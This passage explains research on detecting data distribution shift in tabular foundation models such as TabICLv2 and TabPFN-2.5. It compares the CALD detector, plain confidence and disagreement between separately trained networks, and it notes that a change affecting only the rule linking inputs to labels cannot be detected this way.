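Their own detector, CALD, briefly fine-tunes the last part of the network to stay accurate on a set of familiar labelled rows while contradicting its original predictions on the new rows. These goals conflict less when the new rows are unlike the familiar ones, so an unusually low loss on the familiar rows is a sign of shift. With TabICLv2, CALD flagged as many harmful batches as plain confidence did, 95% on average, and raised no alarm on 57% of the others. With TabPFN-2.5, it flagged only 77% of harmful batches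 and raised no alarm on 47% of the others. The researchers also used known shifted data to choose CALD's learning rate for these results. Plain confidence is therefore a reasonable first check, but finding out whether an alarm matters still requires checking a few new labels by hand.

Another signal is disagreement between separately trained networks, which Hülskamp and colleagues had predicted would grow outside the prior. They tested this with eight full-size copies of the TabICLv2 architecture, each trained on different synthetic data. They compared 30 ordinary benchmark tables with 38 that had shifted query rows or exceeded the pretraining limits on rows, columns or classes. Typical disagreement, measured as the distance between predicted distributions, was about four times as high on the second group. But two networks chose different classes for only about 2% of rows in that group, compared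 with 1% in the ordinary tables. Most of the 38 tables were unusual in size, and only 18 had shifted query rows, so the result is stronger evidence about large tables than about drift.

None of these signals can detect a change that affects only the rule linking inputs to labels. If a bank tightens its definition of default while its applicants stay the same, a frozen network receives the same inputs as before, so its predictions, confidence and disagreement with other networks don't change until someone adds rows with the new labels to the context.
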